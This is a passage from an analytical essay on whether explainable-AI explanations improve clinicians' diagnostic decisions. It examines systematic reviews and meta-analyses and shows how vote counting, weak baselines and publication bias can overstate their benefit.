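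Some of those results are weak evidence of what explanations do. One of the increases comes from a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, in which those who found AI results more explainable were also more willing to use AI. But people who already like AI may find it easier to understand. Another increase comes from a study that did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. One of the three studies without a clear effect involved only two physicians.

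Neither review compares combined explanations with single forms. The medical-imaging reviewers grouped studies by type of method, and listed every type when a study used several. Researchers have rarely tested rules on medical images. Of the 101 uses of an explanation method in the review, 45 were gradient-based heatmap methods and only four were rules or decision trees. Rosenbacke and colleagues compared studies of images with studies of tabular data. One study in their review, with 41 medical practitioners, is relevant to combinations because it found that people skip long and redundant explanations.

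The medical-imaging review also mentions an experiment that compared one form of explanation with two. The reviewers left it out of their counts because people had designed the explanations by hand. The 92 radiologists in the experiment made 2,760 decisions, and neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced their over-reliance on wrong advice. The review mentions no group that saw the numerical attributes alone. In the chest X-ray experiment, adding a heatmap to text did reduce over-reliance among doctors and students, so the benefit of combining forms may depend on which forms are combined, on the readers' expertise or on both.

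### How a useless explanation can win most of the votes

The medical-imaging reviewers accepted either AI without explanations or no AI as the baseline for diagnostic decisions. A comparison with no AI can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction. One of their examples of a positive result is the neurosurgeons' gain in accuracy with a prediction and a heatmap, but the prediction alone had produced most of that gain.

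A hypothetical example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose doctors are right in 70% of cases without AI, in 78% with the AI's label, and in 78% with the label and an explanation. Twenty teams each compare 400 independent decisions made with the label and explanation against 400 made without AI. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30}{400}+\frac{0.78\times0.22}{400}}\approx0.031$$

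A difference is significant if it exceeds about 1.96 standard errors, or 6.1 points. The true difference is 8 points, so each team has about a 73% chance of a significant result.

| What the 20 teams compare | True difference | Teams with a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Label and explanation, against no AI | 8 points | about 15 |
| Label and explanation, against label alone | 0 points | about 1 |

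With the first comparison, three-quarters of the teams would report that explainable AI improves diagnosis, even though the explanation in the example has no effect. That share is higher than the 23 out of 34 in the medical-imaging review. With the second comparison, about one team would get a significant result by chance, and that result would be as likely to show harm as benefit.

Publication bias makes the count more lopsided. It arises when researchers or journals publish favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones. If all 15 successful teams publish but only two of the other five do, a reviewer will find 15 positive studies out of 17.

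Selective publication also exaggerates the size of effects, especially in small studies. Suppose an explanation adds 1 percentage point to the accuracy doctors reach with a label, and a team compares 100 decisions with the explanation and 100 without. Only a difference of about 11 points or more would be statistically significant, so any significant gain would be at least about 11 times the true gain. Small studies are common in this field. Of the 51 medical-imaging studies, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians. The reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, and they automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk.

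Vote counting can also hide a real benefit. If an explanation raised accuracy from 78% to 81%, a study with 400 decisions per condition would detect the gain less than one time in five. Most such studies would count as "no effect", although the average gain across all of them would be close to the true gain.

A count of results also depends on how reviewers read each study. One of the two negative safety results comes from a study of ten doctors who, according to the review, complied with the AI 86% of the time even on deliberately misclassified cases. Orlowska's thesis, apparently about the same doctors, gives 86% as the rate for all cases, whether the AI was right or wrong. Without a compliance rate for advice given with no explanation, nobody can tell whether explanations caused the over-reliance. The medical-imaging review's largest study with a low risk of bias had 118 participants who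 were not experts, yet the reviewers seem to include them in their total of 861 clinicians.

Larger samples would not fix the counts for trust, because an explanation that raised clinicians' trust in right and wrong advice equally would count as a success in every study. In the study of 41 practitioners, explanations made people more inclined to accept recommendations but did not help them identify incorrect ones. None of the ten studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed included an attempt to establish how much trust would be appropriate.

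Whether a review counts a study as positive can depend on which outcome the review examines. In one experiment in the trust review, 223 physicians read X-rays with or without marks showing what the AI had found. The marks had no meaningful effect on trust, so the study counts as "no effect". But they made emergency and internal medicine physicians more accurate (p = .042), so a review of accuracy could count the same study as positive. The radiologists did not become significantly more accurate (p = .12).

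### Averages instead of votes

To combine studies with different tasks, a meta-analysis usually divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. Hedges' *g* is this ratio, corrected for small samples. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine articles' experiments on explanations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, with or without explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, which includes language models.

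| Meta-analysis | Comparison | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained advice, against no AI | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained advice, against advice alone | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
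| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People with AI, against people alone | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

Only the second row isolates what an explanation adds to advice. It comes from 11 comparisons with 999 observations. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the average gain is 0.7 points, and the interval runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 3. The heatmap gave the neurosurgeons a similar gain, and so did the outlines and named features for the dermatologists in the first melanoma experiment.

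Some explanations may still be useful even though the average effect is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues give a prediction interval, which estimates the range of true effects to expect in new studies, of −0.59 to 0.74. The largest gain and the largest loss relative to advice alone both came from studies that tested rules. The gain came from a diabetes study that also tested examples, and the loss came from a study that used Anchors rules.

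It is unclear how far these results apply to clinicians, because most of the nine articles were about tasks such as judging beer reviews or recognising dog breeds. The team also excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, to avoid learning effects. This was reasonable, but it ruled out designs like those of the melanoma and neurosurgery experiments.

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI outperformed people working alone by nearly the same amount whether the AI gave explanations (0.62) or not (0.65). This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison, because the experiments with explanations may have differed from those without in their tasks, people or AIs. Some p-values for these subgroups don't match their confidence intervals, so the table may contain an error, but a gap of 0.03 would be negligible in either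 direction.

The meta-analysis suggests that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to whether the person or the AI is better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either (effect size 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (−0.54). The later melanoma experiment fits this pattern, since the dermatologists were less accurate than the AI even with its explanations. But the data don't fully support the advice to move on from explanations, because the meta-analysis recorded only whether the AI gave an explanation, not which kind. The average could therefore hide a useful combination of explanations.

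*AutoAnalysis*, by contrast, found significantly larger gains over people alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Again, this compares different experiments, so the same pattern would appear if more capable AIs were also more likely to explain their answers. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. They call the analysis exploratory and say that controlled experiments are needed. Because they included only generative AI, their result provides little evidence about heatmaps or rules for image classifiers.

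*AutoAnalysis* used AI agents to search for papers, select them and extract the figures. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a different AI model audit a larger sample. Errors in how the agents coded explanations could still have affected the result.

In both meta-analyses by this team, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains for people with AI over people alone (p = 0.002 in 2024 and p < 0.001 in 2026). This is a sign of publication bias, because chance alone would make small studies' results too high about as often as too low. Small studies may differ for other reasons, such as easier tasks, but the average gains of 0.64 and 0.53 could well be too high. Neither meta-analysis found a significant pattern of this kind when comparing people with AI against the better of the two alone.

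*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the newest meta-analysis devoted to explanations. It covers 27 articles, three times as many as Schemmer's, and compares advice with and without explanations using data from 7,706 participants. Explanations added a small gain on average, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. This supports the concern that weaker studies overstate the benefit of explanations.

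Haag also compared attributions, counterfactuals and examples, and found no significant effect of explanation type on performance. He grouped anchors, a type of rule, with counterfactuals, so the result does not show how rules compare with attributions. Like the other meta-analyses, his does not compare a combined explanation with its parts.

### How few papers test explanations on people

Reviewers can only summarise the studies that exist. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, estimated how often researchers test their claims on people. With a research librarian, they used keywords to find 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability, then searched those papers for terms that indicate an evaluation with people. Only 253 papers (1.4%) contained such terms, and the figure in the title implies that at most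 182 of these tested their claims on people. Earlier counts covered far fewer papers. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, two examined about 25 papers each and a third examined 300.

Searching by keyword lets researchers cover thousands of papers, but it misses studies that describe their participants in unexpected words. It may also pick up papers that mention explainability without proposing an explanation for people to use. The true share of explainable AI papers with user studies is therefore probably higher than 1%. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 such papers, more than twice as many as the 253 that Suh's search terms found. Even 607 would be 3.3% of Suh's 18,254 papers, although the two teams may have drawn on different sets of papers.

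The medical-imaging reviewers had a similar problem. Although they searched specifically for surveys and questionnaires, they discarded 90 papers because no healthcare professional had evaluated the explanations, and kept 51.

More user studies with the usual designs would not be enough. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 papers had no baseline for comparison or no placebo explanations (empty explanations like those in the nutrition app experiment). Most also involved people and settings unlike those the system was meant for.
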